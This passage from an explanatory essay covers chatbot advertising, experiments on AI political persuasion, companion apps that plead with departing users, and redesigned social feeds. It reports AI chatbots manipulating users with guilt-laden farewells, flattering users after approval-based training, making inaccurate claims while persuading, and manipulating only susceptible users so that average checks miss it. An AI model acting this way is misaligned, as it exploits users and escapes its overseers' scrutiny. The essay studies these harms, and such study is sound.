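Their evidence consists mostly of companies' statements and published research. According to the University of Cambridge, it includes a 2023 OpenAI post asking for data that "expresses human intention", a Shopify director's remark that chatbots would get the user's intent explicitly, and an Apple framework that helps developers predict what someone will do next. This shows that companies want to infer what people are trying to do, but not that any of them sold those inferences or changed anyone's plans. A company building an assistant that served only its user's interests might say the same things, because any assistant has to work out what its user wants in order to help.

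Chaudhary and Penn accept that the intention economy was "more aspiration than reality" when they wrote. Conversable Economist only partly agrees that it would be new, since Vance Packard described in 1957 how business manipulates people's desires. However, the advertisers Packard described could not hear each customer explain her plans, as chatbots can.

In this argument, a company might sell access to people who already have a plan, much as a search engine sells advertisements shown to people who type "folding bicycle", or it might change their plans. Selling access is now a large business, and experiments on persuasion give some idea of how feasible changing plans would be.

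### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. At the end of August, the business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

Advertisements in ChatGPT appear below the answers. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system chooses them using the "context and intent" of the conversation and, if the user allows it, signals from her wider use of ChatGPT. Advertisers can describe the conversations they want to appear beside, and compete in a second-price auction that also takes relevance into account. OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026)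 reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auctions.

OpenAI's *Advertise in ChatGPT* promises businesses a way to reach people in "moments of real intent". Its example is a conversation about building a garden fence, followed by an advertisement for a cedar panel. This user probably has an intention in Bratman's sense, because he has settled on a fence and is working out how to build it. The advertiser offers him a means. Many other users are still comparing options, so what the industry calls "intent" often comes before any commitment.

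OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers cannot see conversations. During the test, it also kept ads away from topics such as health and politics and from users it believed to be under 18. People can avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or, on the free plan, by accepting fewer messages a day. In March the company reported that ads had no effect on its own measures of users' trust. Outsiders could test whether ads influence answers by asking the same questions many times from accounts with and without ads.

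A company that keeps advertisements separate from its chatbot's answers could later choose to combine them. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), a research proposal, identifies parts of a model's network that make it more likely to recommend a particular brand. The platform would then offer advertisers a menu of prices for different strengths of recommendation. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) models how to price advertisements inside an answer when a budget airline values a family planning a cheap holiday more than a business traveller. OpenAI is also working with the firm Smartly on advertisements that reply to the user, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is hiring ad-tech firms to make ChatGPT ads talk back* (2026).

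Part of Chaudhary and Penn's forecast has therefore come true. Advertisers bid for placements that a system assigns partly by inferring what people are trying to do. OpenAI's published rules prohibit the more worrying part of the forecast, which is advertisers paying to change the chatbot's advice.

### Chat data, generated videos and shopping

A conversation with an assistant can also change what a person sees elsewhere. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that Meta uses people's interactions with its AI to personalise advertising and that Microsoft has designed advertising formats for its Copilot assistant. When Meta announced its policy in October 2025, it said it would also use these interactions to help select posts. Someone who chatted about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. If Maya asked Meta's assistant about commuting,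 her feed could fill with bicycles even if she had never watched a video about them.

In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched Sora, both feeds of short AI-generated videos. Software made the clips from users' descriptions, so the ranking system still chose among things that people had asked for. OpenAI said at the launch that it was not optimising Sora's feed for time spent. A company that did optimise for time spent could have the system generate clips itself and adjust them until they kept a particular viewer watching. In Kleinberg's model, the available content limits how moreish a platform can make its feed, and generated video could raise that limit.

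OpenAI also began letting some American users buy products inside ChatGPT that month. Sellers paid a fee on each sale, but OpenAI said the fee did not influence the product results. When several shops sold the same item, however, whether a shop offered this checkout was one factor in its ranking.

An agent that completes purchases could close much of the gap between intention and action, because it would not forget or miss the moment to act. This would help Maya if she had decided on the bicycle after a week's thought. But it would also turn a passing impulse into a purchase before she had time to reconsider, removing the delay that Simon's father recommended.

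### Conversations that change political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on whether chatbots can change people's minds, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then discussed an issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and afterwards rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

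Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Some techniques from research on persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Talking with GPT-4.5 was about 50% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the British study was much larger and so better able to detect a difference of three or four points.

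Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, which counts against the idea that a chatbot's power would come from tailoring its message to each user's psychology. But the models had little information about the participants: at most their opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that has talked with someone for a year has far more information, and the experiments did not test how it could use it.

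The most persuasive settings were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Inaccuracy did not seem to make the models more persuasive, since telling one model to invent evidence made it no more convincing. More probably, a model that has to make 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

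A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained, which is fairly durable for a single conversation. The researchers measured beliefs or attitudes by asking how much people agreed with statements, but did not ask what they planned to do about them.

Later models may well be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that AI is more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, however, reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less successful at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it politically biased.

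### Candidates and planned votes

Experiments on voters come closer to measuring intention. In late summer 2024, David Rand and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans rate their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and then talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured one of them. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points toward him, while Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points toward her. The effects were weaker but still detectable a month later.

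The conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. A voter who rates her own candidate at 90 and moves four points toward the other still has an easy choice. As in the experiments on gaze and search results, a small influence matters mostly when the choice is close.

Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots arguing for a less favoured candidate before the 2025 elections moved people about ten points. The largest shift came among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, perhaps because fewer of them had firm views on it. Rand calls the American effect modest but substantially bigger than expected from campaign advertisements, though people can look away from advertisements.

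Some evidence also suggests that intentions are harder for AI to change than attitudes. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. It found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing intentions. The meta-analysis appeared in 2023, so most of its experiments used much weaker systems than today's.

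### Chatbots that ask people to stay

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Some users say goodbye before closing the app, which lets the software detect when they intend to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat records. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

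They then tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Among 1,000 replies from PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai, 37.4% used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and sold no premium features, used no such manipulation in 200 replies.

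To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion gave one of six replies, after which people could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read the same kinds of reply and rated how likely they would be to give up the app:

| Reply to the farewell | Time stayed | Further messages | Likelihood of giving up the app (0–100) |
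|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper reports that manipulation raised engagement up to 14-fold, which seems to refer to the number of messages. Measured by time, the most effective reply kept people in the conversation about 80 seconds longer. It worked by making them curious, and they did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than the control group did. It also did not make them more likely to want to leave the app for good, so a company that tracked only engagement and cancellations would see no reason to avoid it.

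These experiments measured behaviour directly, which most persuasion studies do not. Of 250 people who kept talking after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite to the chatbot. They still intended to leave, and the reply had only delayed them. But the researchers had told participants to say goodbye, so the intention was partly assigned. They also followed participants for only a single session, so the study does not show whether such replies make people use an app more over a month.

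### How training on approval can reward manipulation

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the farewells to companies' interest in keeping users, but an audit of replies can't show what caused the farewells. A company might have instructed the chatbot to produce them. The chatbot might also have been imitating clingy characters in fiction, or have learned to produce them in training.

Developers commonly train chatbots by asking raters or users which replies they prefer, training a second model to predict these preferences, and then adjusting the chatbot to produce replies with high predicted scores. Suppose users ask whether to put their savings into a friend's business. If 60% approve of a frank warning and 75% approve of warm encouragement, training favours encouragement. Users rate the replies long before they find out what happened to the money. Training can therefore produce flattery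 that nobody intended, because it strengthens whatever earns approval, whether by helping people or by pleasing them.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users excessively. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had held flattery in check. In a 2024 study with simulated users, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that chatbots trained on user feedback learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these made up only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. A company that checked only average conversations would have missed the manipulation.

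Hackenburg's team tested a related procedure on real people. They trained a model to predict which reply would most change a person's opinion, and had the chatbot pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This made the open-source chatbots 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Because the procedure rewarded persuasion directly, the result does not show how often training for approval has the same effect.

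### An assistant that works for its user

The phrase "intention economy" originally meant nearly the opposite of what Chaudhary and Penn describe. Doc Searls used it in a 2012 book for a market in which customers announce what they want and sellers respond, with no need for surveillance. ProjectVRM's *The original and the eventual intention economy* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, arguing that because an agent representing a person already has information about what she wants, sellers have no attention to capture or desire to manufacture.

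Such an agent could read Maya's feed for her and pass on only her friend's message and a few posts she would be glad to have seen. It could remind her about dinner before she started on the videos. Piccardi's browser extension has already reordered feeds without the platform's help. Engagement records don't show when an app has displaced someone's plans, but Maya could tell the agent what she had opened the app to do, so it could prevent this.

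People often consult an assistant because they have not decided what they want, so we cannot assume, as this argument does, that the agent already knows. An assistant that helps them decide also influences the decision. Whether it serves the user's interests depends on its objective and on who pays for it. A company that sells subscriptions instead of advertising still has an interest in keeping people talking, and several of the companion apps in the audit sold subscriptions.

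The persuasion experiments also leave out competition for people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, because their most persuasive conversations were long and full of facts, and few people may choose to have them outside a paid study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign's chatbot moves the opinions of people who talk to it by ten points, that one voter in 50 does so, and that 40% of the effect remains after a month. Average opinion among all voters would have moved by 0.08 points by then. The voters who talked to the chatbot would probably be those most interested in politics, who are often the hardest to persuade.

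This limit applies less to an assistant that people already consult. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, who already give it their attention for other reasons. In the experiments a chatbot argued openly for one side, but the psychologist Jacob Teeny told Science News that influence in ordinary use could be harder to notice. Someone might ask what to cook and be told in passing that the suggested dish is a candidate's favourite.

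## When steering attention wrongs a person

An assistant that slips a remark about a political candidate into a recipe seems to do something wrong, even if the recipe is good and the remark is true. Every way of selecting content steers attention, even a chronological feed, so steering alone can't be the fault. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what makes some steering objectionable, and a single case helps to compare them.

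Daniel is 45 and wants to be fit enough to go hiking with his daughter. He starts watching exercise videos for beginners and lingers on a few in which men show how their bodies have changed. The feed shows him more of these, many of them by trainers who sell supplements. Two months later, on a Sunday night after a week of missed workouts, he sees an advertisement for a protein powder with a countdown clock, and he subscribes for $60 a month. Whether anyone has wronged him depends on details this outline leaves out, and the accounts differ on which details matter.

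### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, happen in the open. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People govern their own lives only if they can, at least in principle, recognise and endorse their reasons for acting.
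2. People cannot take an influence into account if they are unaware of it.
3. Covert influence that exploits a weakness can therefore lead them to act for reasons they do not endorse, or toward ends they did not choose.
4. Such influence harms their autonomy, even if it leaves them better off.

On this account, the advertisement is acceptable if it appears when Daniel searches for protein powder and tells him what the product contains. It is manipulative if the system has inferred that he buys when he feels ashamed and shows him the advertisement at those times. The paper's own example is a psychiatrist whose advertisements reach people thought to have depression at the times of day when they probably feel worst. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "useless" or like a "failure". Facebook said it had never used this information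 to target advertisements.

The countdown clock is harder to classify, because Daniel can see it and probably knows what it is for. Susser and colleagues hold that once people recognise an attempt to tempt them, they can weigh it like any other consideration, so the attempt to manipulate them has failed. This seems too lenient, because users stayed longer when companion apps openly displayed pleas not to leave. Some philosophers therefore drop the requirement of secrecy and call influence manipulative if whoever exerts it doesn't care whether it gives people good reasons. A feed built only to maximise engagement would often fit that description.

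Susser and colleagues also require the influence to be intentional. A model trained on clicks might learn, without anyone at the company knowing, that men like Daniel buy on Sunday nights. One could reply that if a company sets a system to search for such moments, it is responsible for the ones the system finds.

On this account, hidden influence also wrongs people when it helps them. If the feed had secretly got Daniel to exercise, it would still have harmed him by making him "opaque to himself", although Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit could justify the harm. They also think a cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers by putting healthier food at eye level. By that standard, nearly every ranked list is suspect, since few people consider how an item's position affects whether they open it. The paper suggests that manipulation may come in degrees. Otherwise, almost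 everything would probably be wrong on their account.

### Distraction from goals and values

Daniel could understand exactly how the advertisement works and still lose months to the feed. James Williams's *Stand out of our Light* (2018) distinguishes three levels of distraction. A person loses the "spotlight" when they do something other than what they meant to do at that moment, as when Daniel watches a video instead of going for a run. They lose the "starlight" when they drift away from their higher goals and values over time. They lose the "daylight" when they lose basic capacities, such as reflection, that they need to have goals at all.

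Williams starts from the premise that technology should help people pursue the goals they would choose on reflection. But digital technologies "privilege our impulses over our intentions", he writes in *Extracts from Stand Out of Our Light*, and people who follow their impulses for long enough may come to value different things. The design therefore works against them, even if each video is harmless. Williams compares this to a GPS that changes the destination rather than just taking a wrong turn. He noticed the change in himself when he began thinking up clever posts to collect likes. Similarly, Daniel may find that he now mainly wants to look like the men in the videos. The protein powder may serve that goal quite well, and this can happen without anyone deceiving him.

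People also change their goals for good reasons. Daniel might discover that he loves lifting weights. Williams says that people who have lost only the starlight can still tell when they are not living by their values, so one possible test is whether Daniel would disown the change on reflection. This test doesn't work if he has also lost the capacity to reflect. The evidence that feeds cause such changes is thin. Williams relies largely on his own experience and on broad trends, such as falling support for democracy in countries with similar media, which could have many other causes.

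White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, objects that Williams and other critics rely on a "control argument", which holds that screens capture attention automatically, that people cannot prevent it, and that the lasting loss of control harms them. White replies that attention also depends on motivation and past rewards, and that targeted advertising often fails. About a third of clicks on display advertisements are accidental or come from bots, and the share of people who click on banner advertisements has fallen from 44% in 1994 to less than 1%.

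This is a good reply to anyone who thinks screens control people, but critics need only claim that people lose control often enough to mind. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports this weaker claim, since most participants chose to limit their use when given a tool for doing so. Even a low click rate can produce many sales when millions of people see an advertisement.

White's own explanation adapts an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Someone buys a step counter to become healthier, then starts to care about the number of steps instead of health. Nguyen calls this "value capture". It becomes "value collapse" when the person stops noticing anything the number leaves out. Daniel might count grams of protein and forget about sleep or the hikes. He could still pay attention to them, but he would have little motivation to.

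This would explain how an app could harm people who ignore its advertisements. To show that values direct attention in this way, White cites laboratory evidence that past rewards draw attention, but the experiments did not test whether anyone's values became simpler.

### Whether the market is noxious

Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, assess the attention economy as a whole. They use a framework from the philosopher Debra Satz, on which a market can be "noxious" if it does badly enough on any one of four tests:

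- It causes extreme harm to individuals.
- It harms society, for example by damaging the institutions that democracy needs.
- It depends on people whose understanding or self-control is weak.
- It exploits people who need something too badly to refuse the terms.

They conclude that the attention economy fails all four. Their case for harm to individuals rests largely on surveys analysed by the psychologist Jean Twenge in 2017. Teenagers who spent at least three hours a day on electronic devices were 35% more likely to have a risk factor for suicide, and mental health problems rose from about 2011, as smartphones spread. Castro and Pham also cite a few other studies, including an experiment in which people who quit Facebook for a week became more satisfied with their lives. Later, larger experiments on adults found that leaving Facebook improved well-being only slightly, and Castro and Pham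 acknowledge that social media may make older people less lonely. Their statement that the market's noxiousness is "no longer plausibly in doubt" was therefore too strong, at least about harm to adults. The evidence on whether feeds polarise society is also mixed.

Their case on the other two tests is stronger. They cite *Hooked*, a design manual in which Nir Eyal tells developers to prompt users, reward them unpredictably and get them to put something of their own into the product. They also quote a teenager who said that people who stay off social media might miss out on plans. Bursztyn and colleagues later measured this problem among students and found that many stayed on platforms they wished did not exist.

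Daniel's purchase looks fairly innocent on these tests, because he is an adult who can easily refuse the powder. It would be more troubling if he were 14, or if his running club organised everything through the app, so he couldn't avoid the feed without losing touch with the club. The club's organiser might then share the blame. *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist* (Aylsworth and Castro, 2022) argues that people have duties to others, as well as to themselves, in how they deal with the attention economy.

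### Desires a person endorses

Daniel may want the powder and wish that he didn't. Harry Frankfurt called such a wish about one's own desires a second-order desire. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, uses the idea in an argument about authenticity:

1. People live more authentically when they act on desires they endorse on reflection.
2. Feeds choose what to show mainly on the basis of behaviour, such as clicks and viewing time.
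3. This behaviour does not reveal which desires people endorse.
4. Feeds therefore cannot track those desires, and their design tends to frustrate them.

The third premise is easy to accept, and the model by Kleinberg and colleagues also starts from it. Amartya Sen applied it to economics in the 1970s. Brown gives the example of a smoker. An observer cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a cigarette or ashamed of it.

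The conclusion is less secure, because a system that can't identify the desires people endorse may still satisfy many of them. Impulses and considered wishes often agree. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, people preferred the newest tweets to the ranked ones only when the tweets were political. Feeds therefore probably frustrate second-order desires more on some subjects than on others.

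Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. The philosopher Casey Doyle has argued that people who defer to algorithms about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that House did not defer to the recommendations, because they prompted a question that she answered herself.

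Recommendations can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts only because of where she lives. Daniel might likewise take a feed full of supplements as proof of his vanity, when it mostly reflects what other members of his gym watch.

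### What separates a feed from a friend

All these accounts have to explain why Daniel could have a complaint against the feed but not against a friend who talked him into joining a gym. Advertisers played on people's insecurities long before the internet. Castro and Pham trace the practice of attracting an audience to sell it to advertisers to the *New York Sun* in the 1830s.

Susser and colleagues accept that manipulative advertising is old, but point out that a billboard cannot detect when someone is vulnerable and appear at that moment. Castro and Pham contrast feeds with talk radio. A listener can easily turn a radio off, and other stations don't learn what he was listening to. These differences could make an old wrong more common and more effective without creating a new kind of wrong, in which case some traditional advertising was wrong too.

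A desire also isn't suspect just because it came from outside, since nearly all desires do. Brown describes a mother who asks her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. She may change what he wants, but she does it by helping him understand what the job involves. It seems natural to ask whether a person would still accept an influence after learning how it worked. Daniel might be grateful for the exercise videos but resent the timing of the advertisement. However, two months of the feed may have shaped his answer, and there is no neutral version of him to ask instead.

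### What each account would require of a limit

Susser and colleagues doubt that ordinary privacy notices would remedy hidden influence. Daniel would need to understand who was influencing him, how and why, and a notice that explained all this might be too long to read. Brown wants explanations of how a user resembles the "similar users" whose behaviour the system relies on, but nobody yet knows how to explain the most complex systems clearly.

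Castro and Pham take tobacco regulation as their model and propose health warnings on apps, independent ratings of each app's risks, and limits on children's access. They prefer strengthening users' agency to heavy-handed restrictions. But the tobacco research they quote also lists higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free policies among the most effective measures, so it does not support relying on warnings alone. Warnings about addiction could also backfire, since Anderson and Wood found that reading one made Instagram users feel less in control.

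Consent would resolve the complaint about hidden influence only if Daniel understood what he was agreeing to. It would resolve Castro and Pham's complaint only if he could refuse without losing something he needed. Brown would have the system ask people what they want to see, but recognises a drawback. If House had chosen everything herself, she might never have come across the playlist. Brown therefore suggests that a system could tell users what pattern it has detected and ask whether they want more of the same.

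Williams's account requires a different objective. In 2014 researchers from Facebook and Cornell University reported that they had reduced either the positive or the negative posts shown to some 700,000 users for a week, which very slightly changed the emotional tone of what those users wrote. Many people condemned the study as secret manipulation. Williams thought these critics had missed an opportunity. Facebook had shown that it could measure whether a design improved or worsened people's emotions, so the public could demand that it use this ability for their benefit. Yet Susser and colleagues might still consider a feed that quietly cheered Daniel up manipulative, so a limit that satisfies Williams's account might not satisfy theirs.

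Outright bans fit the hidden-influence account best. Susser and colleagues want less collection of personal data, because data reveal people's weaknesses, and they note that Americans tolerate less interference in elections than in shopping. A ban on timing advertisements to moments of distress would also follow from their argument. (Some laws already prohibit certain kinds of manipulation.)

A stricter limit makes it more likely that someone else's judgement will replace Daniel's. He may still want the powder after learning everything about how the advertisement reached him. He may also owe his new exercise habit to the same personalised feed, so a ban on personalisation could do him more harm than good. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would choose better. That preference is a reason to distrust officials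 who would overrule people's choices, as well as advertisers who would manipulate them.

This objection is weaker against some limits than others. A ban on exploiting Daniel's shame would still let him buy whatever he liked. A daily limit that he set himself would enforce his own judgement, and students who stay on a platform only because their friends do might welcome a rule that applied to everyone. But a regulator who removed supplement videos from adults' feeds would override the wishes of people who had thought about it and still wanted to watch. To justify that, the regulator would need evidence that the videos themselves cause serious harm, which studies of time spent on apps cannot provide.

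## Tests of redesigned feeds and user controls

Some limits would change only how readily the feed offers Daniel supplement videos, leaving him free to watch them. A company could rank posts by something other than engagement, let users adjust the ranking, or make it easier to stop using the feed. Companies and outside researchers have tested versions of all three. The public results usually cover time spent or visits and seldom revenue, but a company that sells advertising generally earns less when people spend less time on its feed.

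### Ranking by more than engagement

X's formula adds up predicted reactions. A company can also include other terms, such as the probability that the viewer would call a post worth her time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence on these additions. It draws on published and leaked documents and on a day-long workshop with 18 people from industry and academia, representing seven large platforms. Several of its authors work for such companies, so they know of evidence that outsiders cannot check.

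To use survey answers, a platform asks a small random sample of viewers about a post and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Even weak predictions can matter across millions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers about whether posts were "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

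Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. People often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it might anger others. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Choosing questions this way can make a company's own judgement look like its users' wishes.

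Quality ratings give a post the same score whoever is looking at it. The scores come from paid raters, models trained on their work, or simple rules that detect features such as clickbait and copied text. Pinterest also uses signals of this kind. Social Media Today reports that the company says ranking purely for engagement can promote the "car crash we can't look away from".

Two tests suggest that ranking for quality can reduce use at first but increase it over time. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these people were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

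According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for a week or two. On that schedule, YouTube would have rejected a change that later increased viewing, and Facebook would have dropped terms that kept people active.

Long-term retention would be a better guide, but it is hard to build into a formula. Finding the weights that maximise retention takes many large, long experiments, so companies can try only a few combinations. Workshop participants thought deliberate or effortful actions, such as saving a post or writing a long comment, predicted retention better than quick ones.

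In Kleinberg's model, a moreish feed eventually drives the user to leave abruptly, and retention reflects that loss. But retention also counts the students who stay on Instagram only because their friends do, so a high figure doesn't show that people are glad to be there.

### Rewarding approval across a divide

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing readers see three posts. One simple bridging score multiplies the share of each group that approves:

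| Post | Left-wing approvals | Right-wing approvals | Total | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing politician | 80 | 4 | 84 | 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.03 |
| Explanation of a tax plan | 40 | 35 | 75 | 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14 |
| Video of a puppy | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 |

Ranking by total approvals puts the attack above the explanation, and ranking by bridging score reverses them. The puppy post comes first either way. Unless designers treat political posts separately, bridging could replace them with posts about pets.

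The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes on X, in which users write corrections to posts and rate one another's corrections. The software does not ask raters about their politics. It looks for patterns in their past ratings, using a model that is roughly:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If one camp likes a note and the other doesn't, the last term accounts for the pattern and the note's own helpfulness score stays low. X displays a note only if that score is high enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Twitter's researchers found that notes chosen this way seemed more helpful and were better at correcting false information.

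Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that reposts of a misleading post fell by nearly half once a Community Note appeared. Over the post's whole lifespan, the reduction was only about 12%, because much of the sharing came before the note. Community Notes chooses which notes to show but does not rank posts, so its record provides little evidence of what a whole feed built on bridging would do.

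Jason Burton and colleagues tested bridging on posts themselves, in an experiment that the University of Copenhagen describes in *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*. First, 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 stated their beliefs before and after reading three of the posts. Posts that both liberals and conservatives had approved increased agreement between the two groups in some cases. People who read posts that their own side had approved ended up with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than people who read any other selection.

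Readers nevertheless rated posts from their own side as more insightful. A company that replaced clicks with the survey question "Was this insightful?" might end up with the more polarising feed. The experiment measured beliefs minutes after people read three posts, so it can't show whether either effect would last or grow.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A much longer test took place on live platforms during and after the 2024 US presidential campaign. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five redesigned ones, three of which had won a competition among researchers. They used a browser extension like Piccardi's to change people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. Their extension could add posts as well as reorder them.

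The main measure was an index of affective polarisation, which combines people's warmth toward each party's supporters with how comfortable they would be having them as friends:

| Feed | What it did | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software scored as curious, compassionate or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 s.d. |
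| Add News | Inserted news on subjects the reader followed, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 s.d. |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
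| All five combined | | −0.027 s.d. |

These effects are very small. The combined result was barely statistically significant and was one of ten main outcomes, so it needs replication, though all five estimates were in the same direction. The gap between warmth toward one's own side and warmth toward the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points in Piccardi's experiment, but that figure measured only warmth toward the other party, whereas the gap in the Challenge narrowed partly because people cooled toward their own side.

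The results are also weaker evidence about bridging than the feeds' names suggest. Only Diverse Approval selected posts by whether people on both sides of the divide would approve of them, and it relied on a language model to predict that approval. The two "bridging" feeds scored posts on their wording. The estimates are too imprecise to show which of the five designs worked best.

The change in time spent was also small, at least on computers. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Diverse Approval, however, reduced time on X. If the overall increase on X is real, X's own ranking was not maximizing the time people spent there. Stray's team says it does not know why X differed (Prosocial Ranking Challenge, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*).

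Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 s.d.), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. News about political opponents may be unpleasant to read even if it makes people less hostile, and those two feeds also displaced posts people might have valued. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without significantly worsening users' experience. None of the designs, including Add News, had a significant effect on well-being, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

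Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups. They expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because it would also apply on phones, people would share less hostile material, and writers would have a reason to change their tone. The Polish party's statement that it had turned negative to suit Facebook's weights gives the last reason some support, but an experiment on scattered individuals cannot test it.

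William Brady and colleagues had more control over the ranking because Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds. They ran an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American partisans around the same election (Northwestern University, 2026). Some participants got a feed ranked for engagement, some a chronological feed, and some a new feed that gave less space to extreme users.

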